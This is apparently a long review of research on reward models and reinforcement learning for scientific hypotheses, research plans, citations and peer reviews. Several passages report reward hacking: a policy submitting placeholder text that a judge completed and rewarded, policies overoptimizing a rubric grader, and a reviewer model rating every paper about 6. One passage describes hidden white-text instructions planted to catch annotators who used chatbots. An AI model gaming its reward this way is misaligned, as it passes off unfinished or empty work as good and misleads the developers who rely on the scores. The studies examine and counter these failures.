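Training on biology alone added 3 to 6 percentage points, so biologists evidently share some standards that other scientists do not. In chemistry, pooling data across fields helped on every criterion, but these figures are uncertain. If the 5,000 test pairs have the same mix of fields as the preprints, only about 150 come from chemistry, and sampling error alone would typically move each figure by 4 points.

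Three general-purpose reward models that rank near the top of a standard leaderboard, including two from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, scored between 47% and 55%, no better than guessing. Training on people's preferences among ordinary answers therefore seems to carry over poorly to scientific hypotheses.

The model judges' accuracy is harder to assess because it depended on how they were asked. When they scored each hypothesis separately, some fell well below 50%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash managed only 30% on novelty. The judges tended to give both hypotheses the same middling score, and every tie counted as a mistake, so a low result does not mean that a judge usually preferred the wrong hypothesis. When the researchers asked which hypothesis was better, the same judges reached 53% to 61%. The strongest, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web, scored 61% on novelty, 59%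 on feasibility and 61% on probability. The biology model's lead over that judge is 8, 3 and 6 points, much smaller than the "up to 27%" in the paper's abstract. The judges' answers changed when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or reworded the question, so a developer could not rely on them as they stand. But the comparison was uneven, because the trained model was given the rater's own hypotheses and the prompt for direct comparisons left them out.

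### Is 61% the right human benchmark?

Bao and colleagues also compare their model with human reviewers. They calculate that reviewers agree with one another 61% of the time, based on peer reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. They took two papers from the same conference and compared the scores from, for example, each paper's first reviewer. If paper A's score was higher than paper B's, they checked whether the second reviewers' scores also put A ahead.

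The two papers have different first reviewers, so A can be rated higher just because its reviewer was more generous. In the survey, one scientist judged both hypotheses, which removes that source of disagreement. Bao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat 61% as a minimum that any reliable model should exceed.

The conference reviewers and the scientists in the survey also judged different material. The conferences were mostly in computing, and their reviewers read complete papers, with results, and gave each an overall score. The scientists read hypotheses of one to three sentences, mostly in biology, and scored them on separate criteria. It is hard to say whether people would agree more or less often on hypotheses than on papers.

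The model is probably not a far better judge than the people it learned from, although taking the benchmark literally would imply that it is. Under the independence assumptions described earlier, reviewers who agree 61% of the time are each right about 73% of the time, so a model that agrees with such a reviewer 67% of the time would have to be right on about 86% of pairs. That is hard to believe of a model that reads a few sentences about an untested idea. More likely, authors would agree with each other on these hypotheses more than 61% of the time, or the model has learned tastes the raters share, whether or not those tastes reflect quality.

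A second specialist's ratings of the same hypotheses would provide a proper benchmark. Only a preprint's own authors rated the hypotheses about it, so the survey does not measure how often specialists agree. The evidence supports the claim that scientists' ratings contain a pattern that a model can learn and that general reward models miss, but it does not show that the model judges hypotheses as well as a scientist does.

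### What scientists rate highly

Bao and colleagues used a regression to work out what made a scientist more willing to pursue one hypothesis than another. Other things being equal, one extra point for probability of truth was associated with 0.31 more points of willingness on the nine-point scale, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The preference for safe ideas was stronger in biology and medicine than in social science, which the researchers attribute to the high cost of failed experiments.

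Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. The researchers measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing. An increase of 0.2 was associated with 0.26 more points of willingness, even among hypotheses with the same scores for novelty, feasibility and probability. The same increase also raised the probability score by about 0.7 points and feasibility by about 0.5, and lowered novelty by about 0.6.

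These ratings may partly reflect knowledge rather than vanity. The authors have usually tested their own hypothesis, and if the evidence supported it, a similar one is more likely than most to be true. They also know that the methods work. But attachment to their own ideas would produce the same ratings, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. Shapira and colleagues suspected that bias would be worst when authors rate answers to puzzles from their own papers, as they did here.

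Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the models' hypotheses, but they did not score them lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. The reward model learned only those three scores, so little of this bias could enter it. Training on willingness alone would have mixed judgements of quality with feelings about AI, which is a good reason to ask experts separate questions.

Bao and colleagues did not train a policy, so we can only infer how one would behave. A developer would first have to combine the three rewards into one. If she weighted them the way scientists do when choosing what to study, the policy would receive a higher reward for a hypothesis that lost two points of novelty but gained one point of probability. Equal weights would still favour familiar hypotheses. By the figures above, moving a hypothesis 0.2 closer to the scientist's own would raise the total by about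 half a point, because the gains in probability and feasibility outweigh the loss in novelty.

A policy with access to a scientist's papers could therefore earn reward by rewording her own ideas. Without that access, it would earn the most reward by guessing what a typical author in the field already thinks. Its hypotheses might well be true more often, but they would be less useful to a scientist looking for ideas she hasn't already had.

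The ratings also cover only what the 26 models wrote. All of them proposed null hypotheses (claims that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated) less often than the human authors did. The reward model was therefore trained on few null hypotheses, and training a policy on its scores would not particularly encourage more of them. A research assistant that hardly ever suggests that an effect is absent is less reliable because it gives a skewed picture of the possibilities.

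### One reward model for each researcher

If scientists favour ideas like their own, each may need a separate reward model. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this and then trained policies. By contrast, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) rewards ideas using a model of the whole research community's preferences, inferred from citations.

The project began with 400 requests that users had submitted to a service called Hypogenic AI, on subjects from machine learning to medicine and law. Five language models each proposed one idea per request. Two researchers, whom the paper calls PhD 1 and PhD 2, each rated the 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2 by how much they liked them. At about three minutes an idea, the average pace in the preprint survey, this would take each of them about 100 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 also rated the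 ideas, scoring each on criteria such as novelty and feasibility, and Gu and colleagues added up the scores.

Each of the five raters then got a separate reward model, based on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B. Each model learned mainly from the order of the five ideas for a request. A formula converted the ratings into shares totaling 100%, with larger shares for higher-rated ideas, and the model was trained to reproduce those shares. For example, ratings of 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1 give the top idea 85% and the next one 12%. A smaller term in the loss trained the model to predict the ratings themselves.

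Gu and colleagues tested every reward model on every rater's choices for 80 requests held out of training. The table shows how often each model ranked two ideas in the same order as the rater, excluding ties.

| Whose choices | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 | Trained on Terra | Trained on Gemini | Trained on Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 67.1% | 60.5% | 54.4% |
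| PhD 2 | 74.6% | 80.0% | 62.0% | 53.0% | 45.8% |
| Terra | 67.3% | 59.9% | 77.4% | 76.0% | 76.8% |
| Gemini | 71.1% | 60.3% | 83.6% | 91.9% | 91.3% |
| Haiku | 71.7% | 60.0% | 82.7% | 90.7% | 91.7% |

Each rater's own model predicted that rater's choices best, which Gu and colleagues take as evidence of individual taste. For the two human raters, the advantage was small. PhD 1's own model beat PhD 2's model by only 1.9 percentage points at predicting PhD 1's choices. Eighty requests with five ideas each yield at most 800 pairs, so that gap is at most about 15 pairs. For PhD 2's choices, the gap was 5.3 points. The researchers also used these same 80 requests to decide when to stop training each model, which slightly favors a rater's own model. They report no confidence interval for either gap.

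So most of what the reward models learned from the two PhD researchers was common to both. Two people are too few to show how much taste varies among scientists, and a biologist and a sociologist might differ far more than these two did. The two may also be unusually alike, since an earlier pilot in the project drew on two PhD students from the researchers' own laboratory.

The larger disagreement was between people and language models. The reward model trained on Haiku's ratings agreed with PhD 2 on only 45.8% of pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. This result gives developers reason to be cautious about replacing researchers with a model judge, although the comparison is not quite fair because the language models followed a detailed scoring scheme while the people gave an overall impression. Reward models trained on the language models' ratings also read a summary of the literature,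 which those trained on the human ratings did not.

### Training a policy to please one researcher

For each rater, Gu and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, to write ideas that the rater's reward model scored highly. The copy wrote eight ideas for each request, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward model stayed fixed, so the rater gave no further ratings.

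A policy can learn to exploit a fixed scorer. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a policy meant to produce research ideas learned to submit unfinished placeholder text instead. The model judge completed the idea itself and gave full marks because its own version matched the target paper.

Gu and colleagues used two defences. In one, another language model rewrites each idea in plain, restrained language before the reward model sees it, removing promotional wording and unsupported certainty. The policy then gains less from sounding impressive, which addresses the problem of raters who prefer confident prose. This works only if the rewriting preserves the scientific content, which the researchers say needs further checking.

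The other defence is a set of penalties. A model judge compares the original idea with a summary of the literature and marks it from 0 to 4 for faithfulness to that literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The reward is

R = taste score − five quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty

Each quality penalty is a quarter of the marks lost, so it lies between 0 and 1. An answer in the wrong format receives a penalty of 2. The length penalty is zero up to 2,000 characters, then rises steadily to a maximum of 2 at 4,000. There is no KL penalty, so these deductions are the only restraint on the model during training.

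The weights may have given the language-model judge more influence over the policies meant for people than over those meant for other language models. Gu and colleagues kept the penalties the same for everyone, and the quality penalties alone can add up to five points. The human ratings span only four points, from −2 to 2, whereas taste scores learned from the language models' ratings run from 0 to 7. When PhD 1's reward model prefers one idea to another by a full point, the judge can cancel that preference by giving the favoured idea four fewer marks in total.

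In one example, the policy was asked for ideas about building practice environments for models that use software tools. Before training, it proposed a framework with changing conditions and several interacting agents. After training on Haiku's preferences, it proposed a controlled comparison between two ways of tracking an environment's state, which is narrower and much easier to test.

### Did the researchers prefer the results?

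PhD 1 and PhD 2 each compared 30 ideas from their own trained policy with ideas from GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025, without knowing which was which. PhD 1 chose the trained policy 19 times and PhD 2 chose it 17 times. Random choices would produce at least 19 out of 30 about 10% of the time, at least 17 out of 30 about 29% of the time, and at least the combined 36 out of 60 about 8% of the time. The results are compatible with either a moderate preference for the trained policies or no preference. To detect a true preference of 60% reliably, the researchers would have needed about 200 comparisons.

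Even a clear win would not have shown that personal taste was responsible, because neither of the two PhD researchers compared their own policy with the untrained model, the other researcher's policy, or a policy trained on the quality penalties alone. Their reward models were so similar that a comparison between the two researchers' policies might well have ended close to a draw.

Only language models judged those finer comparisons. Each of the three preferred the policy trained on its own ratings to the policies trained for the other two, which won between 3% and 37% of comparisons. Terra preferred its policy's ideas to those of the untrained Qwen3-8B in 60 of 76 cases. Gu and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time and asked Terra to compare the results with the full system. Terra chose the full system over the version without the quality judge in 69 of 76 cases, over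 the version without the taste model in 51, and over the version without rewriting in 45. Removing the quality judge, which has no information about the individual rater, made the largest difference. The result for rewriting is close enough to an even split that chance could explain it.

These experiments show that the method can adapt a policy to a consistent rater that scores thousands of ideas by fixed criteria. Human raters are less consistent and get tired, and there is still little evidence that the method works with them.

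### Whether the preferred ideas hold up

Both projects measured what scientists thought of ideas before anyone had tried them. Bao and colleagues' raters estimated how likely each hypothesis was to be true, but nobody tested the hypotheses. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that judging an idea's scientific impact requires carrying out the study.

There is reason to expect the two kinds of judgement to differ. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing their source. The reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than the researchers'. The paper cautions that even experts find novelty hard to judge, and proposes having researchers carry out the ideas.

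In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each, 24 from a language model and 19 from human experts. The researchers spent an average of about 100 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. On a ten-point scale, the effectiveness score for the model's ideas fell from 6.0 before the work to 4.1 after it, while the score for the human ideas stayed at about 4.8. Overall scores fell by 2.0 points for the model's ideas and 0.6 for the human ones. The model's ideas lost their early lead and finished lower on every measure, though with so few projects that final difference could be due to chance.

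For training, the most troubling result is that scores from before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. Even a reward model that predicted the early scores perfectly would have been poor at predicting which projects would succeed. The sample is small, all the ideas came from one field, and the language model used dates from 2024. But both Chicago projects trained on the same kind of evidence as that study's early reviews.

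Developers do not train on the later scores because collecting them costs too much. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per idea, excluding computing and reviews. At that rate, carrying out the 2,000 ideas that each of Gu and colleagues' raters scored would cost more than $5 million, and laboratory work would usually cost more. The preprint survey allows a cheaper test. As other groups publish on the same puzzles, Bao and colleagues could check whether the hypotheses that scientists rated as probable turn out to be true more often than the rest, and whether the reward model picks out the true ones better than the scientists did.

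## Training experiments that use rubrics, citations and peer reviews

Asking scientists to rate hypotheses one at a time is slow, but scientists also record judgements in their ordinary work. A methods section records which controls the authors thought they needed. A citation means somebody found a paper worth mentioning, and in a peer review, a specialist describes what they thought was wrong with it. In 2025 and 2026, several groups turned these records into training rewards. One group extracted rubrics from published papers, an idea that grew out of rubrics written by hand.

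### From physicians' rubrics to rewards

*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, scores models' answers in 5,000 conversations about health using criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion applies to one conversation and is worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer might gain points for telling the user to call an ambulance and lose points for suggesting a dangerous dose. A model judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. When the test came out, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and its older GPT-4o scored 32%.

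*HealthBench* uses rubrics only to measure models, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used them to train one. Physicians could not write rubrics for tens of thousands of medical and scientific training questions, so language models wrote them, guided by a reference answer to each question. Some criteria were essential, others were optional, and some described pitfalls to avoid. A model judge marked the trained model's answers against these criteria, and the marks served as rewards for reinforcement learning.

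The researchers compared this with a simpler reward, the judge's overall rating of each answer without a rubric. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on *HealthBench* and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 0.25 to about 0.33. The GPQA-Diamond gain is better evidence that the answers became more correct, because *HealthBench* itself uses rubrics, which favours a policy trained on them.

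### Extracting the rubric from a paper

A research plan has no reference answer, but a paper describes one plan that worked well enough to publish. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) built their training data from such papers. They took the idea from scientific apprenticeship, in which a supervisor criticises a student's plan before anyone runs the experiment.

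Meta's Llama-4-Maverick read each paper and picked out up to three insights. For each insight, it wrote a research goal describing the problem as the authors faced it before they had the insight. It also wrote 15 criteria that a good plan should meet and a reference solution summarizing what the authors did. Anthropic's Claude-4-Sonnet cut the criteria to ten and chose the best set of goal, criteria and solution for each paper. The machine-learning collection has 6,872 training goals, each from a different paper accepted at NeurIPS or ICLR, two leading conferences. The researchers made similar collections from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

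The model being trained, Alibaba's Qwen-3-30B, received only the research goal and wrote eight plans for it. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans. This grading is useful because the copy also received the rubric and the reference solution, and checking whether a plan includes a particular control is easier than coming up with that control.

For each criterion, the grader looked at the relevant part of the plan and listed any of seven general guidelines that it broke. The guidelines ask, for example, whether the plan says exactly how to do something, whether it overlooks a flaw, and whether a cheaper method would work equally well. A criterion counted as satisfied only if the list was empty. Small graders tended to be lenient, so the researchers told this one to write down the plan's weaknesses before it marked anything. The reward was

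reward = (criteria satisfied ÷ total criteria) − format penalty

The penalty was 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or lacked the markers for its start and end, and 0 otherwise. In early experiments without a word limit, plans grew much longer, because a longer plan is more likely to touch on each criterion. As in Gu and colleagues' experiment, training favoured plans that scored above their group's average and used no KL penalty.

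### Marking a short plan

One rubric from the machine-learning test set is about documentation for software tools. Language models rely on documentation that people wrote for other people, and it is often incomplete or wrong. The goal is to design an automatic system that improves the documentation by learning from the models' attempts to use the tools.

Suppose a policy writes this plan: "A language model reads a tool's documentation, writes 20 test calls and runs them. A second model compares the results with the documentation and corrects anything wrong, missing or contradictory. This repeats for five rounds, and again whenever the tool's developer releases a new version. We will test whether GPT-5 completes more tasks with the new documentation." The table shows how well the plan meets each of the ten criteria, which are shortened here.

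| Criterion | Satisfied? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no manual work | Yes | Models write, run and compare the calls |
| Updates the text repeatedly, using feedback from models' tool use | Yes | Each round uses the results of new calls |
| Corrects inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate text | Yes | The second model looks for all three |
| Handles many tools without a large rise in cost | No | Every tool needs 100 calls, and the plan offers no saving |
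| Keeps up as tools change | Yes | A new version restarts the process |
| Learns by trial and error | Yes | The test calls do this |
| Explores varied uses of a tool | No | The 20 calls could be nearly identical |
| Decides when to stop by comparing successive versions of the text | No | It always runs five rounds |
| Covers complicated parameter settings and sources of error | No | The plan does not say what the calls should cover |
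| Works with different language models | No | It tests only one |

The plan satisfies five of the ten criteria, so its reward is 0.5. A stricter grader might decide that the plan breaks the guideline on specific detail because it does not explain how the system finds out about new versions, which would lower the reward to 0.4. The same plan padded to 800 words would get −0.5.

Goel and colleagues point out that the first five criteria restate requirements from the goal, while the last five test things the goal leaves out. The short plan meets four of the first five but only one of the last five. The published authors' expertise comes in through the last five, but these criteria can also favour the authors' particular solution. For example, a plan that stopped when performance on a separate set of tasks levelled off would also guard against overfitting, but a literal grader would fail it on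 the criterion about stopping.

### What the experts thought of the plans

The researchers then asked 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans by the trained and untrained models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each goal, at 45 minutes per judgement, for a total of 225 hours. After catching an annotator using a language model in an early pilot, the researchers hid instructions in white text in the main study's guidelines. If anyone pasted the task into a chatbot, these instructions would make it include a telltale phrase in its answer.

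The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of judgements, give or take about 5 percentage points. They rated its plans 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the untrained model's. On the researchers' scale, 8 means the plan is clear and has only minor mistakes but still needs some human insight.

All three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals, and all three preferred the untrained model's plan for 2. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of choosing the trained model's plan, whatever the goal, the expected counts would be similar, at about 34 and 3. The comparison suggests that the experts shared a general preference for the trained model but agreed much less about which of its plans were the better ones, though ties in the scores could change the comparison a little.

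The experts also compared the plans on five criteria. The trained model won 77.1% of comparisons on meeting the goal's requirements, 73.4% on the results the plan would probably lead to, and 72.5% on soundness, which included checks for confounders and rival hypotheses. It won only 43.7% on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility. Experts said its plans tested more of what the goal implied, while the untrained model's plans were simpler but often vague.

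The reward explains much of this pattern. Covering one more criterion adds 0.1, while an unnecessary step lowers the reward only if the grader detects it and marks a criterion down for inefficiency. The grader was bad at detecting such steps. Goel and colleagues suggest that scientists can delete superfluous steps, but a newcomer to the field may not know which ones they are.

Experts rated 84% of the rubric criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. This is encouraging, since no person wrote or checked the training rubrics. However, the criteria they rated came from papers that the conferences had selected for special presentation, roughly the top 2%. Training also used ordinary accepted papers, whose rubrics may be worse. The experts also judged only the listed criteria, not whether any were missing. If a published enzyme study had failed to check whether the compound dims fluorescence,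 a rubric extracted from it would probably omit the check too, and a plan would get no credit for including it.

### When the grader's scores stop meaning anything

The model's own grader kept giving higher scores during training. The researchers also had Claude-4-Sonnet, as a stand-in for people, score plans for a separate set of goals. The two graders' scores rose together until about step 120 and then diverged, which is reward overoptimization with a rubric as the reward.

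The list of broken guidelines shows where the two graders disagreed. The training grader kept rating the plans as more specific, but Claude recorded no further improvement after about step 140. When the researchers read the later plans, they found more superfluous detail, which may have misled the training grader, the smaller of the two models. The graders disagreed even more about cost and effort. The training grader recorded steady improvement in efficiency while Claude recorded a decline, and the human experts agreed with Claude on this point. The researchers used Claude's scores to choose the version from step 100, which the experts judged.

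Claude was a questionable stand-in for the experts, though. When it compared the same pairs of plans, it agreed with the majority of experts on 50.0% of goals, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, indistinguishable from chance. It was also far stricter, agreeing only about a third of the time when most experts considered a criterion satisfied. So the two models' standards had diverged by step 120, but this does not show when human experts would have noticed a decline. To find that out, the researchers would have had to show experts plans from later in training as well.

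Combining judges helped somewhat. A jury of Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, deciding by vote, matched the experts' majority 69.2% of the time, but a judge that always chose the trained model would probably have matched it at least as often. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.297 for the jury, give or take about 0.2. GPT-5-Thinking did better on its own, with a kappa of 0.44. Such judges can help a developer compare two models over hundreds of plans, but their verdict on a single plan is not very reliable.

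A developer training the most capable model available would have no stronger model to compare it with. Goel and colleagues conclude that such a developer would need human experts during training as well as at the end.

### Which parts of the method mattered

To find out which parts of the method were necessary, the researchers trained a smaller model with 4 billion parameters. Claude graded its plans, which satisfied 12.0% of the criteria before training and 29.7% after training with the full method. Training with the general guidelines but no specific rubric raised the score to only 20.9%, and training with the specific rubric but no guidelines raised it to 19.8%. Both the expertise extracted from papers, which the rubric supplied, and the guidelines' demand that a plan do more than mention each point therefore contributed to the improvement.

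Adding a KL penalty at this stage of training reduced the score to 23.3%. Choosing the best of three sets of criteria from each paper made almost no difference.

Supervised fine-tuning on the reference solutions made the small model much worse, reducing its score to 3.4%. The model learned to imitate their style, down to the first word, and began to ignore requirements stated explicitly in the goal. But Llama-4-Maverick wrote these solutions and left out many details, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuning on plans that experts write themselves.

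No human experts judged the plans in medicine or the other sciences. According to the jury, training on medical papers raised the share of criteria satisfied on medical goals by 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the judge. The same judges disagreed when they directly compared plans from the trained and untrained models. Gemini preferred the trained model's plan 69.1% of the time, GPT-5-Thinking 60.7% and Claude 28.5%. It is therefore uncertain whether a medical researcher would find the trained model's plans better.

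The medical model also improved on the preprint goals, by more than the model trained on preprints did. This suggests that training mostly taught habits useful in any field, such as being specific and testing rival explanations. Goel and colleagues say that their training may bring out abilities the model already had. For example, it could lead a model to mention a fluorescence check that it knows about but usually omits. A model that had never come across the problem would probably not learn about it this way, since the policy never sees the rubric and is rewarded only for points it happens to produce.

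### Citations as a record of judgement

Rubrics describe what a good plan contains, but not which research is worth doing. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* used citations to judge this, in a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback. Researchers at Fudan University and other Chinese institutions formed 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million preprints published up to the end of 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and appeared at about the same time, but one had at least 8 more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. About 83% of the pairs were in physics.

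The researchers first trained a judge model to predict which of two papers had more citations. The judge read the papers' titles, abstracts and dates, wrote out its reasoning, and chose one. It received a reward of 1 if the citation counts showed that its choice was correct and 0 if not.

They then tested the judge on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, later than the period covered by the training data. A prediction counted as correct only if the judge gave the right answer with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The 30-billion-parameter judge scored 83.1%, up from 71.7% before training, and the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 80.9%, up from 64.7%. The larger judge did almost as well on papers that appeared after the release of the model it was built from, which that model can't have memorized. The test pairs had wider citation gaps than many of the training pairs,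 which made them easier.

The judges performed worse in biology, which accounted for few of the training papers. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, the larger judge scored 70.6%, getting only nine more pairs right than before training. The smaller judge, which supplied the rewards in the next stage, scored 56.3%.

In that stage, a policy read the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and proposed eight follow-up ideas, each with a title and abstract. The judge compared every idea with every other, 28 comparisons in all, and each idea's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won. An idea that beat five of the others received 5/7, or about 0.71. The average reward in a group is always 0.5, whether the ideas are poor or excellent, so the policy learns which of its own ideas the judge prefers.

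### Who judged the generated ideas

Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, compared ideas from the policy before and after training and decided by majority vote, with no scientist involved in the judging. They predicted which of the two papers would have more citations, as the judge had done in training. They chose the trained 30-billion-parameter policy's idea for 81.5% of 200 test papers, and for 83.0% of another 200 papers published later in 2025.

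Most of that gain did not depend on citation data. The researchers trained another policy using an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model, with no citation training, as the judge. This policy won 73.0% of comparisons on the first set of papers and 70.5% on the second. Training the judge on citations therefore added 8.5 and 12.5 percentage points, and with 200 comparisons per test, each gap is uncertain by about 4 points. The rest of the gain came from optimizing against a language model's judgments of what sounds influential, and other language models may produce similar judgments.

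The researchers defend the panel by noting that it picks the more cited of two published papers 84.4% of the time. But the abstract of a published paper describes finished work, whereas the abstract of a generated idea can describe any result, however unlikely. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the scores that human experts gave to ideas predicted little about how the projects turned out, and there is no obvious reason for a panel of models to do better. The researchers acknowledge that nobody tested the generated ideas, and propose carrying some of them out.

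### Do citations measure quality or attention?

A paper can collect citations because it is good, but also because its topic is fashionable, its authors are famous or its claims are controversial. People also cite wrong papers to refute them. A model trained on citations may therefore learn what attracts attention, and a policy trained by that model may learn to propose whatever is popular. In one example from *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, the judge correctly chose a paper about training algorithms over one about generating training data, reasoning that algorithms stay relevant longer and would gather more citations. Its reasons concerned the topic, and it could hardly have checked the results from an abstract.

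The researchers controlled for some sources of attention. They paired papers by subfield and date, which removes the advantage of working in a large field or having had longer to gather citations. They also tested the judges on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and on 245 pairs whose abstracts were especially similar in meaning. Citation training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the judges were doing more than recognizing well-known laboratories or broad topics.

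Their second answer is that the judge also predicts peer-review scores, which reflect the opinions of specialists who read the whole paper. On pairs of ICLR submissions, the larger judge scored 88.5%, up from 76.8% before training. The test was easy because each pair contained one paper from the top tenth of submissions and one from the bottom tenth.

The same judge scored 86.3%, up from 78.1%, at predicting which paper had the higher Altmetric score, which counts mentions in news, social media, blogs and similar sources. The researchers present this as a sign that the judge's skill is general. But they say Altmetric measures attention, not scientific quality, so the result supports the objection at least as well. Citation training improved the prediction of both attention and quality, as one would expect if citations reflect both.

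The paper acknowledges that no such control can remove every bias from citations, and that some important papers go uncited for years. Citation counts also don't distinguish correct papers from influential mistakes, which is a problem for the reliability of a scientific assistant. One could test the judge on pairs of equally cited papers in which only one had survived replication, but the paper does not include this test.

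### Learning from peer reviews

Peer review comes closer to a judgement of correctness, since reviewers look for errors. In *ReviewRL*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write reviews and assign ratings, using data from nearly 18,000 conference papers, mostly in machine learning. Half of the reward depended mainly on how close the model's rating came to the average of the human reviewers' ratings. The score for closeness followed a bell curve. If the curve's standard deviation is one point, a rating that is off by one point earns 0.61 and a rating that is off by two earns 0.14. The other half of the reward came from a model judge, which decided whether the new review was better than a reference review based on human ones.

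The first difficulty was that most papers receive average ratings between 5 and 6. A policy can earn a fair reward by rating every paper about 6, and this one did so when trained without preparation. The researchers fixed the problem by first fine-tuning the model on detailed reviews and by giving more weight to papers with very high or very low ratings.

Reinforcement learning raised the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the reviewers' from 0.34 to 0.63 on 472 later papers, but the typical error fell only from about 1.7 points to 1.6 on a ten-point scale. When Zeng and colleagues removed the model judge and rewarded only ratings and format, the written reviews were no better than before reinforcement learning. A model can apparently learn to predict a score without learning to explain it. The only evidence that the full system writes better reviews is another language model's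 marks, so it is unclear whether authors or editors would agree.

Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, studied the questions that reviewers ask authors. They first fine-tuned a model on questions from real reviews, but it learned the reviewers' tone without asking deeper questions. They then had experts read papers in full and assess 572 questions without knowing which came from human reviewers and which from language models. The experts marked, yes or no, whether each question takes real thought to answer, cites specific evidence from the paper, and concerns the paper's actual content. The researchers trained a small network on these marks and used it to supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

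This reward model matched the experts' marks 72% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-5 without special training. The 72% may overstate its skill, because experts answered "no" far more often than "yes". Based on the experts' average marks, a scorer that always said "no" would be right about 75% of the time on a test with equal numbers of questions from human reviewers and the three language models in the original comparison. The actual test may have used a more demanding mix of questions.

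Unlike Zeng and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues asked people to judge the result. The human reviewers' questions scored an average of 1.57 out of 3, compared with 0.80 for o3, 0.66 for the trained 32-billion-parameter model and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trained model scored slightly higher than Gemini but lower than o3, although Sharma and colleagues write in the abstract that it beats strong baselines. Only 13% of its questions cited specific evidence, compared with 46% of the human reviewers' questions.

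## Training experiments that use expert-checked answers and reasoning steps

Citations and peer reviews record what scientists thought of a piece of work. Questions with known answers are a more reliable basis for training, because a model can't raise its score with confident prose when a program marks only its answer. But the program will also reward a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

### How two errors can earn full marks

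Suppose a biochemist adds 5 microlitres of a 10-millimolar solution to an enzyme test with a final volume of 500 microlitres. She asks for the compound's final concentration in micromolar. The solution makes up 1/100 of the volume, so the concentration is 0.1 millimolar, or 100 micromolar. A model writes:

1. 5/500 = 1/10, so the concentration is 10 × 1/10 = 1 millimolar.
2. 1 millimolar = 100 micromolar, so the answer is 100 micromolar.

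Both steps are wrong. The fraction is ten times too large, and the conversion is ten times too small, because 1 millimolar is 1,000 micromolar. The errors cancel, so the final answer is correct and the program gives full reward. Reinforcement learning then makes the whole solution more probable, including both mistakes. If a scientist later asks for the answer in millimolar, the model stops after step 1 and is wrong by a factor of ten.

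Outcome supervision rewards the final answer, and process supervision rewards each step. An expert labelling the steps in this solution would mark it wrong at step 1.

### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study, compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems with whole-number answers. In the purest outcome-based version, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on those that reached the right number. In the process-based version, the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

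They also trained reward models to choose the best of 96 solutions. One kind learned from whether each solution's final answer was right, and another learned from human labels for individual steps. Annotators compared a solution with a reference and marked the first step containing a major mistake. Earlier steps counted as correct, while that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The researchers discarded about 20% of the data, mainly from annotators who often disagreed with others, leaving 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

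The last column of the table gives the share of solutions with a right answer that human annotators found to contain a wrong step.

| Training data | Method of choosing among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
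| Model's own solutions with right answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

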